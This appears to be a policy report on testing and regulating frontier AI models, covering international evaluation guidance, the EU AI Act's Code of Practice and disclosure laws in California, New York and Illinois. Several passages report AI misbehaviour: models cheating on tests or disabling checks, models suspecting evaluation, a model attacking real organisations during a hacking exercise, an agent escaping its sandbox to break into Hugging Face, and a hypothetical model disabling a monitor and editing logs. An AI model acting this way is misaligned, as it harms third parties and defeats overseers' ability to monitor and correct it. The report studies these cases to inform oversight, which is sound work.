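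An evaluator who follows the guidance first writes down the purpose of the test and exactly what it should measure. The evaluator then finds a benchmark that measures that ability, inspecting the questions where possible. A benchmark can't distinguish between the best models if they all score near the top, and a model that has trained on the questions may score too high.

The advice on elicitation is the most specific. The evaluator divides the benchmark into three sets that do not overlap:

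| Set | Suggested size | Use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exploratory | A few items, such as 2 to 5 | Trying things out and reading the model's answers |
| Tuning | 70 to 80% of items | Improving the prompts and settings |
| Evaluation | 20 to 30% of items | Producing the final score |

According to NAAIMES, evaluators make one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation when they tune their prompts on the same items they use for the final score. The prompts then fit those particular questions, which makes the model look better than it is.

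Splitting the data makes the final score less precise, however. If the two institutes with 100 hacking tasks each set aside 25 for the final score, the standard error of the difference would double to about 14 points, and an 8-point gap would be almost no evidence of a real difference. The network describes the percentages as a rule of thumb and notes that a very large benchmark needs a smaller share for tuning. This doesn't help much with long, realistic tasks, which take a lot of work to write and so tend to come in small sets.

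Evaluators should also run each item several times, check a sample of an AI grader's decisions against human ones, and report the uncertainty. They should keep complete logs, including the model version, the company that hosted it and every setting. They should read the transcripts too, because models sometimes cheat, for example by looking up the answers online or disabling a check they would fail.

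NAAIMES advises evaluators to mark all models' answers in the same way, with the same criteria. It allows them to use different prompts and settings for different models if they want to find the most that each can do, because a prompt that works well on one may work badly on another. Two institutes could both follow this advice and still report scores of 42 and 50 per cent for the same model. Their records would let an outsider work out why, but a regulator with a threshold of 45 per cent still wouldn't know which score to use.

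The guidance sets no minimum for tasks, attempts or effort. Its instructions to evaluators are mostly to document and justify their choices. An outsider could check the documents but would have no agreed way to judge whether the evaluator had tried hard enough, which is what a regulator would most need to know.

The network's guidance also leaves out tests of agents, attempts to break safeguards, uplift studies, assessments that need expert judges, and "propensity" tests of how a model tends to behave. It does not cover how to design a new test or interpret a result. These exclusions cover many of the worst fears about frontier models, such as a model that hacks into companies on its own initiative. Starting with the simplest tests was reasonable, since new evaluators will probably run those first. The members plan to pay particular attention to agents in their next guidance, according to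 UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

### How it relates to NIST's draft

The network based its guidance on a US document, NIST AI 800-2, and refers readers to it throughout for detail. NIST released the first draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft as preliminary, voluntary and aimed mainly at technical staff at organisations that evaluate AI, including developers. The draft has three parts: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. The network's guidance follows the first two closely but has no equivalent of the third. In July, the guidance still linked to the January draft.

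The United States has strongly influenced the network's methods, even though it did not take part in two of the joint exercises. This influence should make the guidance easier for American companies to accept, but a change in US policy could also disrupt guidance that the other members rely on.

NIST's AI 800-3 uses data from 22 frontier models on three benchmarks to show that a more elaborate statistical model, which can allow for some questions being harder than others, often estimates uncertainty more precisely. Evaluators could adopt such a model now, because it needs only the item-by-item results they should already be keeping.

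### The open questions

In February 2026 the members published a list of what they agreed on and what they did not, in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They agreed, for example, that an evaluator should state a purpose, explain the methods well enough for others to repeat the test, check the transcripts for errors and consider different languages. They left five questions open:

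1. Should an evaluator start from a "risk model", a theory of how the ability under test could lead to harm?
2. What should evaluators do first when they lack time, money and staff?
3. Which information should they publish, and which should they keep back?
4. How flexible should a report template be?
5. How should they test a whole AI system, such as a customer service application, as well as the model inside it?

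By July the members had written answers to most of these. Singapore took the question of systems, reasoning that people meet AI through applications and experience the risks there. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) explains why model tests are not enough. It recommends identifying the risks of the particular application, building a realistic test environment, and measuring both the result and how the system reached it. This is sensible for a company about to install one product, but harder to apply to a frontier model that thousands of companies will build into different products. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluations at Stanford University, told NPR, for *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, that each step from models to systems to groups of agents adds more sources of variation.

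Canada favours disclosing as much as possible about model tests, with exceptions. Under *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a paper from ISED, the ministry that houses the Canadian institute, evaluators would report at least the purpose, the method, the exact model and settings, the limitations and any conflict of interest. They would give a confidence interval for nearly every score. For example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95 per cent interval of 74 to 89 per cent, so a rival with 87 correct answers may be no better. Evaluators would withhold dangerous content, methods for defeating safeguards and a large part of each question set.

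That last exception conflicts with the aim of letting others repeat the test. Canada's solution is to give the public a description of the data and let governments and other trusted bodies see more. Institutes in the network could also hold secret test questions themselves. NIST began a similar programme in July 2026, which tests models on data their developers cannot see. It covers quantum science, genomics and public safety at first, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*.

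France's national institute for AI evaluation, INESIA, addressed how to evaluate models with limited resources. According to UK AISI's summary, INESIA advises evaluators to ask which decision the work will inform and what result would change that decision, then run a light test and go deeper only if it finds something. The risk is that a light test finds nothing only because it used too little elicitation. A regulator that adopted this advice would want to specify how much effort even the first test requires.

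The Canadian paper calls report templates useful as long as they stay flexible, because testers and developers can game a rigid format. This does little to answer the fourth question.

Singapore also wants to go beyond guidance and is campaigning for an international standard, as Computer Weekly's *Singapore pushes for global standard to test generative AI* reports. If the standard goes through ISO and the IEC, its test methods may be out of date by the time the committee finishes.

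### Models that suspect a test

Even a well-run test may not predict what a model will do in ordinary use. Meta tested Llama 3's safety by checking whether it would comply with harmful requests. As Paskov and colleagues point out, anyone with the weights could cheaply retrain the model to remove its safeguards, so Meta's result was weak evidence about the risk after release. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how humans might lose control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to use a test to learn much about a model's behaviour outside the test's specific setting. Mallen still thinks the findings can be valuable, and cites strong evidence that current models do not cheat on tasks to pursue a long-term goal.

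A frontier model can also often guess that it is being tested. In 96 per cent of runs in one of the pre-release tests behind UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation, the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网科技) reported. Any test may undercount such suspicion, because a model can suspect a test without writing so.

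A model might suspect a test and still behave as usual, so suspicion alone does not make the result unreliable. The blogger cheema argues in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) that developers should report how much suspicion changes a model's behaviour. Anthropic reviewed transcripts from its automated audits of Mythos 5.2 using tools that read a model's internal state. In 43 per cent of the transcripts, reviewers linked awareness of a test to a real choice that the model made, compared with 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. But cheema found little in Anthropic's published results about whether those choices made the model look safer than it is, or by how much, and readers need that information to correct for the effect.

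Believing that a situation is a test can also make a model behave worse. In July 2026 AISI asked an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, to retrieve protected data from a simulated network as a hacking exercise. AISI left internet access on, as it usually did then, and Anthropic's safeguards against hacking were off. In nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one case it attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software or services that the victims rely on.

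AISI researchers later re-created the situation in simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. The paper advises evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model suspects a simulation. This seems right, since a model that wrongly decides its victims are imaginary is dangerous whatever its motives.

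### What a standard can still fix

Test results are stronger evidence of danger than of safety. If a model breaks into a network during a test, and the transcript shows that it did not cheat, it has that ability. If it fails, it may lack the ability, but it may also have held back or been given poor tools. A law could therefore reasonably impose extra duties on a developer whose model scores high, but should be more careful about exempting a developer from duties because its model scores low.

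A standard could also set the conditions of the test, the simplest of which is time. Several testing organisations have adopted AEF-1, a voluntary standard on minimum working conditions for evaluators, under which an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 working days. NPR reported that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological abilities, agreed with OpenAI to spend five working days testing the company's Astra model and cut back its plans to fit, but got only four. SecureBio disclosed the shortfall because of AEF-1, but the standard could not require OpenAI to wait.

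A standard should also cover internet access and containment. AISI has stopped enabling internet access by default in its hacking tests, and other testers should reconsider it without waiting for an incident of their own. To check whether models behave differently when they recognise a test, a standard could require evaluators to run the same tasks with and without obvious signs of a test and publish the difference. NAAIMES currently only advises evaluators to report any suspicion a model voices that it is being tested, and to discuss how this might affect the result. The comparison would miss a model that recognises both versions as tests, but it would measure part of the problem.

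Shared testing methods would make it harder for a developer to choose a short, weak test and present the low score as evidence of safety, though they would not prove that a model is safe.

### Access by agreement

UK AISI probably has the strongest claim in the network to the skill a regulator would need. It describes itself as the world's largest government team dedicated to AI safety and security research. It grew out of a taskforce the British government launched in 2023 with £100 million. By the time of its first Frontier AI Trends Report, it had tested more than 30 leading models but had mostly shared the results only with government and the companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*.

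The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) cannot approve or ban a model, as Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* explains, and its findings do not bind anyone. Developers give it models before release under voluntary agreements. They have some reason to, because AISI tells them about weaknesses they can fix before customers or criminals find them.

News outlets reported in September 2026 that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US government had reviewed them. AISI published a letter that month stating that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. Ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access. According to The Indian Express, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced in October that AISI was testing the latest generation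 of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Narayan was confident that the testing would continue, but said that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

AISI's December results for Mythos 5.2 show that it had regained early access to Anthropic's models by then. But it had no legal power to demand access to Mythos 5.1, and better test methods would not have helped. A request from a foreign government was enough to make the companies stop cooperating. Britain could pass a law requiring models to be tested before they are sold there, as aviation authorities do with aircraft, but it would then have to be willing to go without any model that wasn't tested.

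The EU's AI Office has the legal powers that AISI lacks. According to Paskov and colleagues, the EU's AI Act lets the office demand information from developers, evaluate their models, ask them to reduce risks and, in serious cases, fine them or take a model off the European market.

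## The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

The AI Office, part of the European Commission (the EU's executive), enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Developers can show compliance by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The Act and the Code together are the clearest case so far of a detailed standard for frontier models backed by a regulator that can take a model off the market.

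### From the Act to the Code

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Its duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The scope article in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) applies these duties to every developer that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

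The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* explains that all these developers must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of what they trained the model on. Some models carry "systemic risk", which is a risk that is specific to the most capable models and could do damage across the EU. Their developers must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

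The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, which is ten times the licensing threshold that Trager and colleagues suggested. A developer can contest this presumption. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute as having systemic risk, based on criteria such as its number of users, its autonomy and the tools it can use.

These duties are brief and general, so the Commission appointed independent experts to write a code with the details. They spent nine months on it, taking comments from companies and civil society, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. The code's transparency and copyright chapters apply to every developer of a general-purpose model, while its Safety and Security chapter applies only to developers of models with systemic risk.

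The Code is voluntary. Under Article 55 of the Act, quoted in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, a developer may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until European standards bodies have written a harmonised standard at the Commission's request. A developer that followed the standard would get a "presumption of conformity", so the Commission would have to treat it as compliant unless there was evidence to the contrary. The Code gives no such presumption. In principle a company could follow all of it and still break the Act, although the Commission would find it awkward to punish a company for doing what the Commission's own experts recommended.

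### How one model would pass through the Code

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces ten commitments and a statement by the people who drafted them. The commitments would apply to a company that is training its most capable model yet, with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and wants to sell it in Europe.

The company must first write a safety framework that defines levels of risk, called tiers, and describes the safeguards needed at each. The framework must also include an estimate of when the company will have a model that reaches a higher tier than any of its existing models. The company must finalize the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and at least two weeks before release. It must then send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. The company must also decide who is responsible for risk. One way to satisfy the Code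 is to have an executive who monitors risk and does not also run research or products.

Next, the company identifies the risks. It must always consider four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; humans losing control of the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and the manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. It must also look for other risks, such as those to public health or fundamental rights, and write scenarios for how each could lead to harm.

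The company then tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe each harm would be. The Code is stricter about elicitation than the guidance from the network of government institutes. Testers must bring out at least as much of the model's ability as likely misusers could, give it tools equivalent to those it will have in ordinary use, and try to detect whether it is deliberately underperforming. A regulator therefore has grounds to reject a test if misusers could easily get more out of the model than the testers did, though someone still has to judge how skilled the misusers are.

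The company uses the results to decide whether the risk is acceptable. Its risk tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. Suppose one tier is the ability to break into a well-defended corporate network without human help, and the model almost manages it. The company must leave a safety margin, because its testers may have missed something or the model may improve with better tools. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it cannot release the model until it has added safeguards and repeated the assessment.

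Those safeguards could include filtering the training data, training the model to refuse certain requests, monitoring its use, or giving access only to vetted customers at first. They must withstand attempts to get around them, and the company must test whether they do.

Under the Code's security commitment, the company must protect the model's weights against insiders and outside attackers. The outside attackers are assumed to be equivalent to about ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and good infrastructure, but no existing access to the company. This is close to the attacker in the third of five security levels defined by RAND, an American research organisation. A company that expects attacks by hostile governments must also plan for them, although the Code does not name these attackers. The Code's measures include a register of every device that stores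 the weights, strong encryption, background checks on staff and barriers to stop the model from copying itself out of the company's systems. A company may replace any of these with another measure that achieves the same purpose. A model is exempt if anyone can already download a more capable one, since a thief would gain little by stealing it.

By the day of release, the company sends the AI Office a Model Report. In it, the company explains why it considers the risks acceptable and what would change its mind. The report also contains the relevant test results, at least five random examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the company's plans for developing the model over the next six months. The company may remove only what national security law obliges it to. The AI Office can accept a shorter interim report by the day of release, and the full one up to 15 business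 days later, if it thinks the company is acting in good faith. The company must usually update the report every six months while the model remains among its most capable, and the public gets at most a summary.

A company that follows the Code can release its model on the same day that the AI Office receives the evidence, without waiting for approval. An airliner, by contrast, cannot carry passengers until a regulator has certified it.

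Independent external evaluators must also test the model before release. The company may skip this if the model is no more dangerous than one it has already assessed, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. It must give evaluators enough time, and the Code's example of a suitable minimum for most tests is 20 business days. Because the figure isn't a fixed rule, OpenAI, which signed the Code, did not necessarily break it by giving SecureBio four days to test Astra. After release, the company must usually give some outside evaluators free access, including to a version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against those who test responsibly, and it can normally delay publication of their findings by no more than 30 business days.

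If something goes wrong, the deadline for the first report to the AI Office depends on the harm:

| Harm that the model led to | Deadline |
| --- | --- |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

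The reporting period starts when the company learns, or reasonably suspects, that its model was involved in an incident. The company then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

In July 2026 an agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. It had escaped from its test environment and was looking for the answers to a test, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). Under the Code, a company would have five days to report a serious breach of this kind.

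### Who signed and who refused

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French company Mistral AI signed the Code (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and objected to the copyright rules in particular. Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act.

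Meta refused to sign the Code but must still comply with the Act. Article 55 requires a developer that follows neither the Code nor a harmonised standard to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. Meta could, for example, submit its own safety framework and test results and argue that they serve the same purpose as the Code. It would have more freedom over its methods, but it could not cite an agreed text if the Commission disagreed. xAI is in the same position on documentation and copyright, under the equivalent rule in Article 53.

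### Burden, vagueness and self-assessment

Companies complain that the Code is a burden. In response, it calls for effort proportionate to the risk and lets small companies comply in simpler ways. It also reduces the work for any model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To qualify, a model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that add no material risk, and there must be no other sign of greater danger. A model released before the chapter was published can serve as the reference even though it never went through the full process. This weakness is limited because a new frontier model will normally outscore the old one and so not qualify.

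The drafters were more worried about the Act's threshold. They wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies, but cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass 10²⁵ FLOP within a few years. They urged the Commission to raise the threshold, make it easier to contest, or add criteria based on what a model can do. This would answer most of the objection. A company that can pay for a frontier training run can also pay for a month of testing, but a small company whose model is years behind the frontier would do a lot of paperwork for little benefit.

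The complaint about vagueness is harder to answer. The word "appropriate" appears dozens of times in the chapter, and the glossary defines it as suitable and necessary to achieve the purpose of assessing or reducing systemic risk, which is too vague to test against. Some requirements are precise enough for an outsider to check, such as the incident deadlines and the five random examples from each evaluation, but most of those for judging whether a model is safe enough to release are not.

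The drafters' defence is that nobody yet knows the best methods and that the technology changes quickly. Their statement named OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus among the most advanced models of July 2025, and a test designed around those two would be of little use now. The Code instead directs companies to use "state of the art" methods, which it defines as going beyond accepted best practice, so its requirements rise as the science improves. The drafters also asked the AI Office to publish guidance continually, and the Commission to revise the chapter about every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. This is a reasonable way to write rules for an immature field, but it relies heavily on the judgement of the officials who must decide whether a company's methods were appropriate.

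The most serious objection to the Code is that each company judges its own risk. It defines the risk tiers, chooses the safety margin and decides whether to release. Two companies that test equally well could set different limits for the same danger and reach opposite decisions, and both might have followed the Code.

The chapter makes the company justify its decision to people who can disagree. External evaluators test the model, and their reports go to the AI Office with the company's own where confidentiality allows. The office can ask for more samples, and the Commission decides whether the company has met its duties under the Act. This is better than self-regulation, but it resembles the arrangement that failed with the 737 MAX, where too few officials knew enough to challenge Boeing. The drafters seem to have recognised this risk, because much of their statement is about hiring.

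### Why there is no European standard yet

The Code was meant to serve until harmonised standards replaced it, but those standards are still far from ready. In 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, the main European standards bodies, to write standards for a different part of the Act, which covers "high-risk" AI systems such as software that screens job applicants. The two bodies missed the April 2025 deadline.

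One reason is that the request came about a year before the EU finished the Act, so the committees had to write technical details for a law that was still changing. The subject was also new, and the committees work by consensus, which is slow.

EU lawmakers responded by postponing the high-risk rules. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the unexpected burden of compliance to late standards and delays in setting up national authorities. It moved the start date from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* notes that the regulation did not suspend or defer the duties for general-purpose models.

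The same amendments did remove the Commission's option to approve a code by a formal legal act, which would have given the code general validity across the EU. Lawmakers reasoned that codes have limited legal effect anyway. The Commission now publishes an assessment of whether a code is adequate.

The Code therefore fills the gap for frontier models. Appointed experts finished it in nine months because they did not need the agreement of national standards bodies, but the Code has a weaker legal status as a result. It already allows companies to rely on international standards that cover the same subjects, so a standards committee could replace it one part at a time, perhaps starting with security, where engineers agree on more.

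### What the regulator can do

The Commission can demand documents and information from a developer, and can fine it for a false or incomplete answer. If the answers are not enough, the Commission can test the model. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted in July 2026, sets out the access the Commission may ask for, including the weights, the source code, the infrastructure that hosts the model and anything else the developer's own employees can use. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging, so that the developer cannot see what the testers try.

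The Commission may also appoint outside experts to run the tests. It must consider whether they have worked for the developer or any other provider in at least the previous 12 months. Independent experts could be hard to find, because most people who know how to test frontier models have worked for or with one of the few companies that build them.

If the Commission finds a serious problem, it can require the company to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. In urgent cases it can block a release before opening formal proceedings, if there is initial evidence of a breach and a risk of serious damage. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion. Before imposing a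 fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply.

The AI Office's powers are weakest on physical inspection. The 2026 amendments let the office enter premises, copy records and impose daily penalties when it investigates certain AI systems, such as a chatbot that a developer has built on its own model. These powers do not cover the developer's duties for the model itself, and they apply only to premises in the EU, so most frontier laboratories are out of reach. To check whether an American company protects its model weights, the office would have to rely on documents, outside security reviews and remote access to the company's systems.

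### Whether the AI Office has enough people

Soares reports that the AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Code's drafters had endorsed a target of 100 for the safety unit and 200 for everyone implementing the Act. If 5 to 15 companies have frontier models, the safety unit has about three to eight people per company to read every framework and Model Report, follow up incidents and prepare tests.

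The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, subject to the 2027 EU budget. Even if all of them went to the safety unit, it would have only 76 people. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which judged the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The amended Act promises the office "adequate resources" but leaves the amount to the normal budget process.

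The skill of the office's staff matters as much as their number. The drafters praised the staff but thought the Commission's hiring rules would make the office lose the best candidates. They recommended UK AISI as a model because it approaches people directly, pays well above normal government rates and hires quickly. They also worried that nobody at the office had time to follow developments at the frontier. Since then, the Commission has appointed Alessandro Abate, a professor at Oxford, as chief scientific adviser, and a panel of 60 independent experts has held its first meeting, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. Such a panel can help interpret results, but it cannot replace full-time engineers who run tests.

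### The first months of enforcement

The AI Office prefers to try persuasion before using its formal powers. It held technical discussions with developers throughout the first year, and the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls these discussions its "first tool of choice". When the formal powers took effect in August 2026, the office opened an anonymous channel for whistleblowers, which the Code's drafters had asked for, and another for companies that build products on someone else's model.

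The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two groups of requests. One group covered security, external evaluations and how companies monitor their models after release, and its recipients reportedly included some of the most advanced developers. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data and had not taken part in the informal discussions. The Commission did not name any of the companies.

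In September, after the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters it was "high time" for developers to get their models under control. He added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. The Commission had not previously raised a recall in public in connection with specific incidents, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). It is also building secure environments where it can test advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

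As far as the public record shows, by early December the Commission had not fined a developer under these rules or ordered a model off the market. That is not surprising after four months, and the requests may have improved some companies' practices without outsiders knowing. But Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that had urged the Commission to act early, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years.

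The Commission also has political and economic reasons to hesitate. When it announced an €890 million fine against Google in July under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". The Commission runs the EU's trade policy as well as the AI Office, so it would have to deal with any retaliation. Withdrawing a leading model would also disrupt the European businesses that depend on it. The Commission would need strong evidence to defend such a decision, which it will struggle to obtain if it has to rely on the developer's own tests.

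## Disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that mostly require frontier developers to publish how they handle the worst risks and to report some matters to the state in confidence. The laws don't give state officials the European Commission's power to demand access to a frontier model and test it.

California's law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains the reasoning behind it. Companies have most of the expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and public bodies then check what they say. The first year suggests that the checking is much harder to arrange than the disclosure.

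### What a disclosure standard could contain

A disclosure standard could cover five things:

- Safety frameworks. SB 53 lists ten topics that a framework must address, including the thresholds at which the company would consider a model dangerous, its use of outside testers and its protection of unreleased weights.
- Model reports. When it releases a model, the company summarises its risk tests, their results and how far outsiders took part.
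- Incident reports. The company tells the state when something has gone badly wrong.
- Reports on internal use. These cover models that the company runs for its own work, which may be more capable than anything it sells.
- Protection for whistleblowers. Staff can report what the company leaves out.

All three state laws require companies to publish their frameworks and model reports. Companies send incident reports and summaries on internal use to the state, which doesn't have to release them under public records laws. A public framework lets anyone compare a company's promises with its conduct. An incident report may describe a security hole the company hasn't closed yet, so publishing it could help an attacker. Companies would probably also be less candid if every report became public.

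Because the reports are confidential, outsiders cannot tell whether officials read them or act on them. The public gets only an annual summary with the companies' names removed. California's first summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

Internal use matters because a model can do damage before anyone outside the company knows it exists. One of the two OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 was unreleased, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule of their choosing. A company that never assessed a model would have nothing to summarise, but it would probably be breaking its own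 framework, which must cover internal use.

### How the three laws differ

The three laws share most of their definitions. They apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. They address "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The definition covers only harm that the model contributes to by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control.

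Most of the duties fall on "large frontier developers", those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, including affiliated companies. Smaller frontier developers must publish a few basic facts and report incidents, but only large ones can be fined for breaking these rules. A start-up with billions from investors but little revenue could therefore fail to report an incident without risking a fine under any of the three laws.

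The table shows the main differences, taken from the texts in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's copy of the RAISE Act and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
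| Responsible office | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the company has good reason to believe an incident occurred | 72 hours after the company has good reason to believe an incident occurred |
| Maximum fine per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
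| Registration of large developers | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Whistleblower protection in the law | Yes | No | Yes |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |

New York's legislature first passed a stricter bill, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The final version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, is closer to California's law, as the law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

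New York kept one important advantage because its office can write rules. The office can add reporting duties, for example on what a company does after an incident, without going back to the legislature. New York's wording on frameworks is also a little tougher. A framework there must describe "in detail" how the company handles each topic, while one in California need only describe how the company "approaches" it.

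All the fines are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine would be 0.002 per cent of revenue for a company with revenue of $50 billion a year, whereas the EU could fine it about 3 per cent. Fines for several violations could add up to more, and a company might care more about its reputation than the money.

*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, argues that the three states have together set a national standard in practice, because developers offer their models across the country. This is plausible, since a company is unlikely to write three different frameworks and will probably find it simplest to meet the shortest state deadline.

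The whistleblower rules differ more than the table shows. SB 53 protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, who can report a serious danger even if the company has broken no law. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. An engineer who trains models and notices the same danger has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of illegal conduct. Illinois's general law is broader because it already protects any employee who tells the government in good faith about a substantial and specific danger to public safety.

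### One incident under all three laws

Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue uses a new model, trained with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, to maintain its own software. On Monday 6 March 2028 an engineer notices that a monitoring system has raised no alerts for a week. By noon on Wednesday the security team has worked out that the model switched the monitor off, edited the logs to hide this, and had collected enough passwords to launch a major cyberattack. Nobody was testing the model at the time, and nobody has been hurt.

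This would probably count as a "critical safety incident" in all three states. Their shared definition covers four kinds of incident, including a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The company would have to report the incident to New York and Illinois by noon on Saturday 11 March, and to California by Thursday 23 March. If the company discovered that the model was about to shut down a hospital's systems, all three laws would require the company to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.

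The report can be brief, giving the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. None of the laws requires the company to stop using the model in the meantime. The company decides whether the catastrophic risk was materially higher, and if it decides the risk wasn't, it doesn't have to file a report.

If a thief copied the model's weights instead, the company would not have to file an incident report in any of the three states until the theft led to a death, an injury or a catastrophe. Under the EU's Code, it would have to report the theft within five days. This is a bad gap, because a state would want to know about a stolen model while there was still time to prepare for its misuse.

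### The first year of SB 53

The first public complaint came within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had classed as a high cybersecurity risk. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's safety framework required safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before the release.

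OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said its framework required the extra safeguards only for a model that combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy (roughly, the ability to work for a long time without help). But it conceded the framework's wording was "ambiguous", and said it had tried to clarify this in the safety report published with the model. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI should have settled any doubt before releasing the model.

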